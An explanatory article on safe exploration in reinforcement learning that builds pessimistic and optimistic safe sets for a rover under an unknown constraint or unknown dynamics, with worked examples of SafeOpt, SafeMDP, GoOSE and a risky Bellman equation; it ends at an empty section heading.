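# Inner and outer approximations of the safe set when exploring with an uncertain model

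## Safe exploration, safe sets and models with error

Safe exploration is learning by acting in an unknown environment without breaking a safety constraint at any step. The problem belongs partly to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the outcomes of its own actions, and partly to control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems. The standard example is a planetary rover. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, tested their algorithm on a rover exploring unmapped terrain. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, open with a rover that has to collect rock samples without knowing which ground is safe.

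Suppose the rover has landed on a flat patch and will tip over on any slope steeper than 25 degrees. It can measure the slope where it stands, with some error, and has to use these measurements to work out where it can go next. Help from Earth would come too late. Mars is about 140 million miles away on average, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, so a radio signal takes roughly twelve and a half minutes each way.

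### Why safety has to hold during learning

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds by trial and error, which is harmless in a video game but can destroy a real machine. Murali and colleagues point out that most methods for learning under constraints guarantee safety only on average or only once the learning has converged. Neither guarantee helps when a single violation can do damage. A rover that tips over during training, for example, cannot continue learning and so never converges.

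The same requirement can be stated in terms of policies. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, where the state is what one needs to know about the system now to predict its behavior (for a vehicle, its position, heading and speed). Learning produces a sequence of policies. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) observes that every interaction is to some degree an experiment while the effects of actions remain uncertain. The learner therefore cannot treat a few trials as risky and the rest as routine.

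Safe exploration is needed when the simulator is poor or missing and the data have to come from the real machine. Yang and colleagues note that where a faithful simulator or a very large dataset exists, the system can learn offline, where crashes don't matter. The safety guarantee is usually probabilistic. Murali and colleagues prove that their rover meets the constraint at all time steps together with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the user chooses. This is much stronger than a cap on the expected number of violations, which a method can respect while still violating the constraint occasionally.

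### Safe now, unsafe later

A constraint function q assigns a number to each state, and the state meets the constraint when q ≥ 0. For the rover, q could be 25 minus the slope in degrees. Flat ground then scores 25, a 20-degree slope scores 5, and a 30-degree slope, which tips the rover over, scores −5. In collision avoidance, q is often the distance to the nearest obstacle minus some margin.

Being safe requires more than meeting the constraint now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so q is still positive, but nothing the driver can do will keep it positive.

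Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works the case out exactly for a robot on a line. Let p be its distance from the wall, v its speed towards the wall and ū its maximum braking deceleration. Stopping takes a time v/ū at an average speed of v/2, so the robot covers v²/(2ū) before it stops. The constraint is only p ≥ 0, but to be safe the robot needs p ≥ v²/(2ū). For the car, with braking of 9.8 metres per second squared, this distance is about 102 metres, and doubling the speed would quadruple it. When p is between zero and the braking distance, the robot has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid hitting it.

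A set of states is control invariant if some policy can keep a system that starts in the set inside it forever. If every state in the set also meets the constraint, the system can remain safe forever. The largest such set contains every state from which any controller could keep the system safe. In Derajić's example, it consists of the states where the robot has enough room to brake, is standing still or is moving away from the wall.

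A rover is slow and can stop almost at once, so braking distance is rarely a problem. The difficulty is getting back, since a crater may have a flat floor and a wall that the rover can slide down but cannot climb. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports an early experiment on Mars terrain data in which the ordinary exploration method promptly got stuck in a crater. The cautious method, run at a safety level of 0.98, covered more ground.

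Any state the rover visits must therefore meet two further conditions. It must be reachable, meaning that the rover can get to it from the known safe region through safe states only, and returnable, meaning that the rover can get back to that region through safe states only. A plateau ringed by cliffs is not reachable, however flat it is, and the crater floor is not returnable. Returnability can be stricter than control invariance. The crater floor may well be control invariant, because a rover could drive around it forever without tipping over, but the rover could not safely leave to explore elsewhere.

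Some problems do not involve moving from one state to another. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) covers safe decisions as well as safe states. A decision may be, for instance, a choice of controller settings for a flying robot. An engineer can try any setting after any other, so the reachability and returnability conditions drop out, leaving only q ≥ 0.

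Because of these differences, which set counts as the "true safe set" depends on the problem. It is always the set one would call safe if one knew the constraint and the dynamics exactly, but it may be the set of all states with q ≥ 0, the largest control invariant subset of those states, or only the part that the system can reach and return from.

### Two things that may be unknown

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the system model and the constraints may each be partly or wholly unknown. Not knowing the model leads to rather different mathematics from not knowing the constraints.

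In one version, the rover goes exactly where its controller sends it, but nobody has mapped the slopes. The dynamics, meaning the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, are known, but the constraint function q is not. The learner takes noisy readings of q at the places it visits. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) worked in this setting. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses the same setting and extends the approach from grids to systems with realistic motion, such as cars.

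In the other version, the constraint is known but the true dynamics f* are not. For example, a rover may have a good map but drive on loose sand, where nobody can say how far its wheels will slip. Yang and colleagues study this case, as do Vignola and colleagues, whose example is a car with unknown handling that has to navigate between obstacles. The data are transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state.

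When only the constraint is unknown, the route to a state is known, and the only uncertainty is the constraint's value there. Unknown dynamics make the motion itself uncertain, and this uncertainty accumulates because each move starts from wherever the previous one ended. A state can then appear safe on the map and still be off limits, because nobody can show that the rover would stay on safe ground after leaving it. Both the constraint and the dynamics can be unknown at once, but the theory is easiest to follow one unknown at a time.

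### What a model with an error bound contributes

A learned model normally gives a single prediction, which is somewhat wrong. An uncertain model gives a set of possible values instead. For an unknown constraint after n measurements, the set at each state x is an interval from a lower bound l_n(x) to an upper bound u_n(x). For unknown dynamics, the model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, such as a ball around the predicted next state. F_n denotes the set of all complete models that agree with the data so far and the prior assumptions.

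The safety argument depends on the uncertain model being well-calibrated, meaning that its sets are large enough to contain the true value everywhere and at every step of learning. If every next state in such a set is safe, then the real next state is safe, because it is one of them. Yang and colleagues deliberately attach no probabilities to the members of the set. Under a strict constraint, even an unlikely next state has to be safe, so its probability makes no difference.

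The most common way to get such intervals for an unknown function is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every point. After the rover has measured the slope in a dozen places, the Gaussian process estimates the slope everywhere else, with an uncertainty that is small near the measurements and larger far from them. Adding a suitable multiple of the uncertainty to the mean gives u_n, and subtracting it gives l_n. The theory of calibration deals with how large the multiple should be. The computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a simple weighted average of nearby readings.

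A Lipschitz constant is a cruder tool that sets an upper limit L on how fast a function can change with distance. Suppose the rover has established that q is at least 5 at some spot, and that q cannot change by more than 2 per metre. Then q is at least zero everywhere within 2.5 metres, so the rover has certified a disc of that radius without driving over most of it. If the limit were 10 per metre, the radius would be half a metre.

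Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose q could take any value at an unvisited place, whatever its values nearby. Then for each such place, one function that fits all the data would be positive there, and another that fits equally well would be negative. The rover could tell them apart only by going there, which it is not allowed to do. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) give a discontinuous safety function as an example of this hopeless case. Yang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for unknown dynamics. Once the safe region is as large as the current model permits, it can grow only if the model improves outside it. All new data come from inside the region, and they can improve the model outside only if the dynamics have some form of continuity.

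Regularity extends knowledge about some states to nearby ones, so exploration also needs a safe seed, a small set of states known to be safe before learning begins. Without one, the first step could be fatal. The seed can be as small as the rover's landing site, provided that the rover can stay there.

The weak point of the whole approach is that these assumptions come from outside the data. Murali and colleagues take L as given, though they argue that it is more intuitive to estimate from data than the smoothness bound that Gaussian process methods usually require. Real ground has ledges, and a planner that assumes an L of 2 per metre would certify a sudden drop beside it as safe. Choosing a generous L guards against this, but it shrinks the certified region and slows progress.

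### Two sets and the gap between them

The pessimistic safe set S^p contains the states that are safe under every model the data still allow, and the optimistic safe set S^o contains those that are safe under at least one such model. If the model is well-calibrated, every state in S^p is safe and S^o contains every safe state. The true safe set therefore lies between them, and Turchetta and colleagues (2019) describe the two as its inner and outer approximations. The safety of states in S^o but not in S^p is undecided. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) expresses the same idea in probabilities. Its pessimistic set contains states that are safe with more than a chosen level of confidence, and its optimistic set contains any state with even a small chance of being safe.

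The inner set, S^p, keeps the rover upright, and a good deal of work in control uses only an inner set. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) computes the safe set by considering every trajectory possible under a bounded model error, and a tighter bound gives a less restrictive set. But S^p may be small because real cliffs hem the rover in or because the rover hasn't measured enough. S^p looks the same in both cases and doesn't indicate which measurement would help. Standing still is perfectly safe, as Prajapat and colleagues remark, but it may well leave the task undone.

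The outer set has the opposite defect. It contains every state that nobody has ruled out, including some that will tip the rover over, so a rover free to roam S^o would eventually reach one. Optimism works well in ordinary learning problems, where trying an overrated option loses a little reward and corrects the mistake, but here trying one may wreck the rover.

The rover's planners can use both sets to sort their targets. They can rule out a rock outside S^o, because further measurements won't show that it is safe to visit. The rover can drive to a rock inside S^p today. If a rock is inside S^o but outside S^p, the planners have a reason to take more measurements at places inside S^p where the readings would help determine whether the route to the rock is safe.

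## Building the two sets when the safety constraint is unknown

Suppose that the rover's motion is fully predictable, that only the constraint function q is unknown, and that l_n(x) ≤ q(x) ≤ u_n(x) at every state x. The simplest pair of sets comes straight from these bounds:

S^p = {x : l_n(x) ≥ 0}

S^o = {x : u_n(x) ≥ 0}

Prajapat and colleagues start from these definitions. The true safe set here is the set of all states with q ≥ 0. A state with bounds on q of 2 and 9 is in both sets, because even the lowest value q could have there meets the constraint. A state with bounds of −3 and 4 is only in S^o, and one with bounds of −8 and −1 is in neither.

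A new measurement doesn't always tighten the model's interval. An unusually low reading can pull the whole estimate down, and in the theory the interval's width is set by a multiple of the uncertainty that grows with n. Most algorithms therefore keep the tightest bounds so far, taking l_n as the larger of l_{n−1} and the newly computed lower bound, and u_n as the smaller of u_{n−1} and the newly computed upper bound. If the bounds at a spot are 0.2 and 1.4, and the new interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1, the running bounds become 0.2 and 1.1. With running bounds, S^p can only grow and S^o can only shrink, so ground that the rover has certified stays certified. However, a single wrong interval also affects the bounds permanently.

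### The Lipschitz step

The bounds can also certify places indirectly. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt for choosing among options when a bad choice does harm. One of their examples is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a badly chosen electrode configuration is often painful. An option is safe if its value is above a threshold, so q is the value minus the threshold. SafeOpt certifies an option x if some option z that it has already certified satisfies

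l_n(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0,

where d(x, z) is the distance between the two and L is the Lipschitz constant. This is the rule that let the rover certify a disc of ground around a single spot. In a test on movie ratings, the seed was one film that the user had given five stars, *Return of the Jedi*, and SafeOpt moved outwards from it to *The Empire Strikes Back* and then *Stargate*.

Sui and colleagues also worked out how far any such procedure can get. If the learner knows q to within ε everywhere in a set S, it can add every x for which q(z) − ε − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S. Starting from the seed and repeating this step until nothing more is added gives the certifiable set, which is the most that a learner can establish as safe if it learns q only to within ε and generalises only through L. SafeOpt uses u_n to pick measurements that might enlarge S^p, but it keeps no outer set of the options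 that could still turn out to be safe.

Many implementations omit the Lipschitz step. Sui and colleagues point out that one can certify an option by its own lower bound alone, which amounts to setting L to infinity, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants of SafeOpt do this. They omit the step because L is hard to estimate for an unknown function, but without L, safety depends entirely on the statistical intervals.

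Prajapat and colleagues use both routes for the inner set. They add to {l_n ≥ 0} every state that the Lipschitz step certifies from at least one z in the domain. They leave the outer set as {u_n ≥ 0}, because applying the same step to u_n over the whole domain could only enlarge it. A state whose own upper bound is already negative would return to the set if a neighbour's upper bound were high enough.

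### Getting there and getting back

SafeOpt can try its options in any order, but a rover has to drive from one place to the next. SafeMDP (Turchetta et al., 2016) therefore adds two operators to the Lipschitz step. It works on a finite grid of states with known moves between them.

Let S be the set certified so far and C the set of candidates that pass the Lipschitz step from S. The reach operator adds to S every state that the rover can enter from S in one move. The return operator starts with S and repeatedly adds the states in C from which one move leads into the set built so far, until nothing changes. On a finite grid this takes no more rounds than there are states. The new certified set consists of the candidates that belong to the outputs of both operators. A ledge whose only exit is a drop onto unexamined ground may pass the Lipschitz step and be reachable from S in one move, but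 the return operator excludes it.

For a rover, safety often depends more on the move than on the place, because a slope too steep to climb may be safe to descend. Turchetta and colleagues handle this by inserting an extra state for each move, with its own value of q, and keeping the operators the same.

They tested the effect of removing a condition by simulating a rover on a 120-by-70-metre patch of real Martian terrain, with a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. A version without the return condition soon reached a state from which no safe path led to its next target. A version that kept the return condition but ignored the slope limit drove across the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. With all the conditions in place, the rover covered more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move.

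On a grid, an algorithm can check every state. For a car with continuous motion, Prajapat and colleagues instead define the corresponding set through whole trajectories. A state belongs to the set if it lies on some trajectory of fixed duration T that starts and ends in the known safe region and stays inside a given set S throughout. Taking S to be {l_n ≥ 0} gives the inner set, {u_n ≥ 0} gives the outer set, and {q ≥ 0} gives the true safe set in the reachable-and-returnable sense. Their algorithm searches directly for a suitable trajectory by solving an optimal control problem, without listing the members of these sets.

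### GoOSE's inner and outer sets

The 2019 algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues (2019), called GoOSE, maintains an outer set alongside the inner one. For any set S, it uses two operators:

p(S) = {x : l_n(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S}

o(S) = {x : u_n(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0 for some z in S}

The pessimistic operator p is the Lipschitz step from SafeOpt. The optimistic operator o uses the upper bound instead of the lower one and subtracts the tolerance ε, since noisy readings can determine q only to a chosen accuracy. GoOSE starts from the previous round's certified set, applies p, keeps only the points that can be reached and returned from, and repeats these two steps until the set stops changing. The result is the new inner set. GoOSE builds the outer set the same way from the same starting set, using o instead of p.

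SafeMDP makes only one such pass per measurement, so on a chain of m states where each state's lower bound certifies the next, it needs m − 1 rounds, while GoOSE needs one. GoOSE's advantage depends on good lower bounds at places the rover has not measured, which a Gaussian process can supply. If those bounds come only from L, repeating the step does not help, because the distances add up along the chain.

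For the reach condition, the text of the 2019 paper requires a safe path to every certified state, but the operator in its appendix follows moves through any state, safe or not. The two definitions differ when moves are one-way, and an implementation should restrict the path to certified states. SafeMDP avoids the problem because its reach operator takes a single move from an already certified state.

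The optimistic operator is easy to misread because it looks like a mirror image of the pessimistic one. Both of GoOSE's sets approximate the safe decisions reachable from the seed. Turchetta and colleagues say that the outer set excludes decisions that are unsafe with high probability, but o(S) also excludes some safe ones. A state x is in o(S) only if S contains a state z where q might be high enough to certify x from a distance. It is not enough that q might be nonnegative at x itself.

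This makes the outer set a bound on what the rover can ever certify from the seed. Suppose ε = 0. No future lower bound at z can exceed the true q(z), which is at most u_n(z). If u_n(z) − L·d(x, z) is negative, measuring at z can never certify x. If it is negative for every z in the outer set, x will never pass the Lipschitz step, though it may still be safe. The set {u_n ≥ 0}, in contrast, contains every safe state, including those the rover cannot certify. The two sets should have different names, such as the seed-limited outer set for GoOSE's and the plain outer set for {u_n ≥ 0}.

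*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* grows its outer set by applying the optimistic step to the previous optimistic set, whereas GoOSE applies it to the pessimistic set each time. Murali and colleagues initialise both of their sets at the seed. An optimistic set that starts at the seed and can advance by only one move per measurement leaves out distant states at first because it has not reached them yet, so a state's absence early on is not evidence that the state is unsafe.

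### Nine cells in a row

A small example shows how much the two sets can differ. A rover moves left and right along cells numbered 0 to 8. The true values of q are 2.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0.7, 0.3, −0.2, −0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, so only cells 5 and 6 are unsafe. The Lipschitz constant is 1 per cell, the smallest valid value because q rises by 1.0 between cells 6 and 7. Each reading is within 0.1 of the true value, the seed is cell 0, and ε is 0. For simplicity, every reading in this example equals the true value, but the rover has only the error bound, so it still allows for an error of 0.1 either way.

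The rover measures cell 0 and gets bounds of 1.9 and 2.1. The lower bound certifies everything within 1.9 cells, which means cell 1. At cell 1 the bounds are 1.5 and 1.7, and the lower bound certifies cell 2. At cell 2 they are 1.0 and 1.2, and the lower bound just certifies cell 3. At cell 3 the lower bound is 0.6, but cell 4 is one cell away and certifying it would take a lower bound of at least 1.0, so the rover stops.

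For the cells that the rover has not visited, L still gives bounds, which widen by 1 with each cell beyond cell 3:

| Cell | True q | l_n | u_n | Inner set | Seed-limited outer set | Plain outer set | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
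| 4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.8 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 2.8 | no | no | yes | no |
| 6 | −0.6 | −2.4 | 3.8 | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.4 | −3.4 | 4.8 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | 1.0 | −4.4 | 5.8 | no | no | yes | yes |

The seed-limited outer set is also cells 0 to 3. The upper bound at cell 3 is 0.8, so even the most favourable value there could not certify cell 4, and the upper bounds at cells 0, 1 and 2 are too low to certify it from further away. Before the rover measures cell 3, the upper bound there is 2.2, which would be enough to certify cell 5. Cell 5 has a still higher upper bound, so certification could continue to the end of the row. All nine cells therefore stay in the set until the fourth measurement, which removes five of them at once.

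The plain outer set still contains all nine cells, and it always will if we know only a Lipschitz constant L for q. Wherever the rover measures safely, q is at least zero, so the upper bound there is too. The bound only rises with distance from that point, so safe readings and L can never prove that another cell is unsafe. A Gaussian process sometimes can, because it may extrapolate a falling trend past the last reading.

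Safe cells 4, 7 and 8 are missing from the inner set. Cells 7 and 8 lie beyond unsafe ground, so the rover could not drive to them even if it knew q exactly. Cell 4, however, is right next to a certified cell. The states that the rover can safely reach and return from are cells 0 to 4. These make up the true safe set in this sense, but the seed-limited outer set leaves out cell 4. Even a perfect reading of 0.7 at cell 3 would not certify cell 4, because the Lipschitz step would still fall 0.3 short.

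Cell 4 is out of reach partly because the grid is coarse. Suppose the rover could stop between cells, and q changed evenly from one cell to the next. From cell 3 it could drive safely to position 3.6, read 0.46 there, and certify ground up to 3.96. A reading at 3.96 would then certify cell 4. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that, in practice, coarse grids make the method too cautious but fine grids require more computation.

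Real readings also scatter. If the reading at cell 2 had been 1.0, the bounds there would have been 0.9 and 1.1. The lower bound would have been too low to certify cell 3 and the upper bound too high to rule it out, so cell 3 would have been in the gap. A second reading of 1.15 would give an interval from 1.05 to 1.25 and tighten the running bounds to 1.05 and 1.1, which is enough to certify cell 3.

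### When the rover may slip

All of the operators so far assume that a move always ends where the rover intends. On sand or ice the rover may slide into a neighbouring cell, which can make a path planned through safe cells unsafe to drive. Shinde and colleagues keep GoOSE's general scheme but let each move have several possible outcomes with known probabilities. In their paper, high values of q are dangerous and a state is safe when q is below a threshold, so the upper bound on q gives the pessimistic set. Reversing the sign of q restores the convention used here.

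The Lipschitz step barely changes, except that it now subtracts ε in the pessimistic operator as well as the optimistic one. The reach and return operators change much more. The new return operator keeps a state only if some action there has a chance of leading back towards the certified set S and no chance of leaving the candidate set C.

One pass of this test is not enough. Suppose that from state A the rover returns to S with probability 0.9 and slides onto a ledge B with probability 0.1. B meets the constraint, but no route leads from it back to S. On the first pass, B fails and A is kept, because both of A's outcomes are in C. If the algorithm stopped there, it would certify A even though the rover gets stranded from it one time in ten. Shinde and colleagues therefore run the test again with only the kept states as candidates. A now fails too, because B is no longer a candidate. They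 repeat the test until no more states are removed. The remaining states form a control invariant set from which the rover, replanning after each slip, returns to S with probability 1, although the number of moves can't be known in advance.

An arrival operator replaces the reach operator. It counts a new state as reachable if some action from a certified state could lead to it and every other possible outcome of that action has passed the return test. Shinde and colleagues build the inner and outer sets with the same two filters and start both from the previous inner set, so their outer set, like GoOSE's, is limited by the set it starts from.

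They compared their method with a version of GoOSE that could check its next intended state and plan again if it looked unsafe. In 80 simulated runs across eight maps, the rover moved as intended with a probability of 0.35 and otherwise slid to one side. The modified GoOSE reached the goal in 35% of the runs and broke the constraint in 65%. The new method reached the goal every time without a violation. Slipping this often is an extreme test, and the planner had the exact slip probabilities, but the comparison shows how much GoOSE's guarantee depends on predictable motion.

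The version for continuous motion is weaker. Shinde and colleagues drop the return condition because tracking the sets takes too much computation, so the rover can get stuck. They also drop the Lipschitz step and compare the model's bounds directly with the threshold, averaging over where a move might end. Over 425 runs, this version reached the goal 70% of the time, compared with 42% for the modified GoOSE, and broke the constraint in 7% of runs, compared with 50%. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process.

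They also apply the method to a robot arm that must push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. Each container gets its own inner and outer sets, and the arm may go only where the inner sets of all the containers overlap. Staying in the overlap keeps every container upright but may leave the arm no way back. The arm's motion is uncertain because nobody knows how a container will respond to a push, so the user has to choose how much randomness to assume. In 55 simulated trials, assuming less randomness gave 82% success and 4% violations, while assuming more gave 76% success and no violations.

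## Building the two sets when the dynamics are unknown

Suppose the rover has a good map but drives on loose sand, so the constraint function q is known but the true dynamics f* are not. F_n is again the set of models still consistent with the data. The true safe set here is the largest control invariant set on which q ≥ 0.

When the constraint was unknown, the worst case at a state was a single number, l_n(x). When the dynamics are unknown, the worst case depends on both the rover's actions and the true model, so the definitions must specify whether the rover picks its policy before or after it learns the model.

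### One policy for every model

A state is pessimistically safe if a single policy keeps the rover safe from there under every model in F_n. It is optimistically safe if some policy keeps the rover safe under at least one model. Write safe(x, π, f) if q never becomes negative when the rover starts at x and follows policy π under model f. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two sets are

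S^p = {x : ∃π ∀f ∈ F_n, safe(x, π, f)}

S^o = {x : ∃f ∈ F_n ∃π, safe(x, π, f)}

Swapping the quantifiers in the first line gives a different set, {x : ∀f ∈ F_n ∃π, safe(x, π, f)}. It contains the states from which every model has a safe policy, though the policy may differ between models. If f* is in F_n, all these states are truly safe, because some policy is safe under f*. But f* is unknown, so knowing that a state is in the set doesn't identify which policy the rover should follow.

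A small example shows how the three sets differ. Suppose the sand drags the rover either left or right, in the same direction everywhere, and no measurement so far shows which. F_n then contains two models. The rover starts at the top of one of four ramps and can't stop until it reaches the flat ground at the bottom, where it can stay forever. If it goes off the edge on the way down, it tips over.

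State t is the top of a wide ramp, and driving straight keeps the rover on it under either drift. State s is the top of a narrow ramp, where the rover has to steer against the drift and goes over the edge if it steers the wrong way. The ramp at v has a bank on the right, a drop on the left and no room to steer, so driving straight works only if the sand drags the rover to the right. The ramp at w has collapsed halfway down.

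| State | Action | Sand drags left | Sand drags right | In S^p | Each model has a safe policy | In S^o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | straight | safe | safe | yes | yes | yes |
| s | steer left | unsafe | safe | no | yes | yes |
| s | steer right | safe | unsafe | no | yes | yes |
| v | straight | unsafe | safe | no | no | yes |
| w | straight | unsafe | unsafe | no | no | no |

State s is truly safe whichever way the sand drags, but a rover placed there would have to guess the direction. State v is truly safe only if the sand drags to the right. Both states are in S^o but not in S^p. Once the rover has measured the drift somewhere else, s joins S^p whatever the result, while v joins S^p if the sand drags to the right and drops out of S^o otherwise.

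Solving each model separately gives two of the three sets. The safe states are t and s if the sand drags left, and t, s and v if it drags right. The union of these safe sets is S^o, and their intersection is the set of states where each model has a safe policy. This method can't give S^p, because solving the models separately doesn't show whether the same policy works in both.

### Zones and the risky Bellman equation

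Yang and colleagues compute the inner set on a finite grid of states and actions. They work with pairs (x, u) of a state and an action, because one action at a state may be harmless and another fatal. They call a set of such pairs a zone. Let F_n(x, u) be the set of next states that at least one model in F_n predicts for the pair. A zone is feasible if it passes two tests:

1. Every state that appears in the zone has q ≥ 0.
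2. For every pair (x, u) in the zone, every state in F_n(x, u) also appears in the zone, paired with some action.

A rover that takes only actions from a feasible zone always reaches a state where the zone contains another action, so it never has to leave the zone. The union of two feasible zones is also feasible, because a state-action pair from either zone still leads only to states in that zone. The union of all feasible zones is therefore the largest one, which Yang and colleagues call the maximum feasible zone. The states that appear in it form the inner set.

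Listing every feasible zone would take far too long, so they compute the largest one through a function G. Let N be the number of steps until the rover violates the constraint if it starts with the pair (x, u), then acts as well as possible, but always lands in the worst next state in F_n. They define G(x, u) = γ^N, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. G is 1 if the violation is immediate, a small positive number if it is distant, and 0 if it never happens.

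G satisfies what they call the risky Bellman equation. With c(x) = 1 if q(x) < 0 and c(x) = 0 otherwise, it reads

G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) · γ · max over x′ in F_n(x, u) of min over u′ of G(x′, u′).

If the state already violates the constraint, the right-hand side is 1. Otherwise it is the value of the rover's best action u′ at the worst next state x′ the sand could produce, discounted by γ for the step that has passed. The rover chooses u before x′ is determined, as pessimism requires.

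To solve the equation, one starts with any function G and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest difference between two candidate solutions by at most γ, so there is only one solution and the iteration converges to it. The starting function still matters in practice. If G starts at 0 everywhere, the first round marks the states with q < 0, the next round marks the pairs that may lead to them, and so on until no new pairs appear. The pairs that remain at 0 are exactly the maximum feasible zone. If G starts at 1, its value at the safe pairs keeps shrinking but never reaches 0, so the user has to choose a cut-off. With γ = 0.9, a violation 100 steps away gives G of about 0.00003, so any cut-off above that would count the pair as safe.

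Yang and colleagues compute only the inner set. The optimistic version is a derivation made here, and it needs one change, a min over next states in place of the max:

G^o(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) · γ · min over x′ in F_n(x, u) of min over u′ of G^o(x′, u′).

We now assume that the sand takes the rover to whichever possible next state lets it last longest. Lasting longer means a larger N and a smaller γ^N, so this is the next state with the smallest G^o. Taking a minimum over next states, like taking a maximum, can't magnify differences, so each round still shrinks them by at least a factor of γ and the same iteration works. G^o is 0 for exactly those pairs from which some sequence of actions and possible next states keeps q ≥ 0 forever.

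In the ramp example, G is 0 on the flat ground and 1 for a rover that has tipped over. Driving straight from t can lead only to flat ground, so both equations give 0. Either action from s can lead to flat ground or over the edge. The max comes from going over the edge, so G = 0.9, and the min comes from reaching flat ground, so G^o = 0. State v gets the same two values, and w gets 0.9 from both equations. If F_n contained only f*, each state-action pair would have a single next state, and both equations would give the true safe set.

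### When the error can change at every step

Both equations apply F_n(x, u) separately at each step, so they allow behaviour that no single model in F_n produces. For example, they allow the sand to drag the rover left on one ramp and right on the next, although neither of the two models in F_n does.

This makes the inner set smaller. Suppose a wide ramp leads onto the narrow one at s. On the wide ramp the rover sees which way it drifts, and a policy that remembers this can steer correctly at s, so one policy works under both models. The risky Bellman equation still allows the sand to drag the rover either way at s, regardless of how it drifted on the wide ramp, so the top of the wide ramp is excluded from the inner set.

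It also makes the outer set larger. Suppose the rover has to drive down the ramp at v and then down its mirror image, which has the bank on the left and the drop on the right. The rover can't get down both ramps under either model. But the optimistic equation lets the sand drag right on one ramp and left on the other, so S^o includes a state it should exclude.

Both sets remain valid, because a policy that is safe however the error changes is also safe when the error is fixed, and a state that is hopeless even with a changing error is also hopeless with a fixed one. But the sets can be much looser than the data justify. Suppose the rover travels between 80% and 120% of any distance it is told to drive, and the percentage never changes. If it is told to drive five metres out and five metres back, it ends up where it started. A step-by-step calculation has to allow for four metres out and six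 metres back, which leaves the rover two metres from its starting point.

The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) computes an ellipsoid that contains every state possible after one step, then another that contains every state possible from anywhere in the first, and so on. It accepts a plan if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one fits inside a region where a known controller keeps the system safe. On a simulated pendulum, planning four steps ahead let the algorithm explore more than planning one step ahead. With five steps, the last ellipsoid grew so large that exploration slowed down. Berkenkamp expected the longest horizon to work best eventually, once enough data had shrunk the ellipsoids.

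### Sets of policies

The looseness disappears if each model in F_n is a complete function that stays the same throughout a plan. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and defines its sets over policies instead of states. A Gaussian process for each coordinate of the next state gives an interval at every state and action, and F_n contains the functions that lie inside all the intervals computed so far.

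Their policies run for a fixed number of steps H, and every policy has to end in a known safe region X_n, where a backup policy can keep the system under every model in F_n. Ending there replaces the requirement to stay safe forever. They define three sets:

Π^p = policies that meet the constraints and end in X_n under every f in F_n

Π^{*,ε} = policies that do so with a margin of ε under f*

Π^{o,ε} = policies that do so with a margin of ε under at least one f in F_n

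A margin of ε means that the states and control inputs stay at least ε inside their limits and the final state is at least ε inside X_n. The first set is pessimistic, the middle one contains the policies that are truly safe with a margin, and the last is optimistic. A state is pessimistically safe if some policy in Π^p can start from it.

The system also has bounded random noise, and all three sets require safety for every possible noise value. The optimistic set is therefore optimistic only about the model. The rover can use more data to learn which model is right, but the noise will keep varying.

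Like the ε in GoOSE's outer set, the margin allows for the limit on how accurately the system can learn. A policy that has to pass an obstacle more closely than that accuracy allows might never become certifiable. The user can make ε as small as they like if there is no noise; otherwise, it has a lower limit proportional to the size of the noise.

If all three sets used the same margin and f* were in F_n, each would contain the one before it. With the margins as defined, a policy that clears a rock by less than ε can be in Π^p but not in Π^{o,ε}. An implementation that compares the two sets should allow for this.

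Π^{*,ε} may also consist of separate pieces, and moving between them would mean trying unsafe policies. Prajapat and colleagues therefore prove their exploration results only for truly safe policies connected to Π^p by a continuous path of truly safe policies.

### Computing the worst case from sampled models

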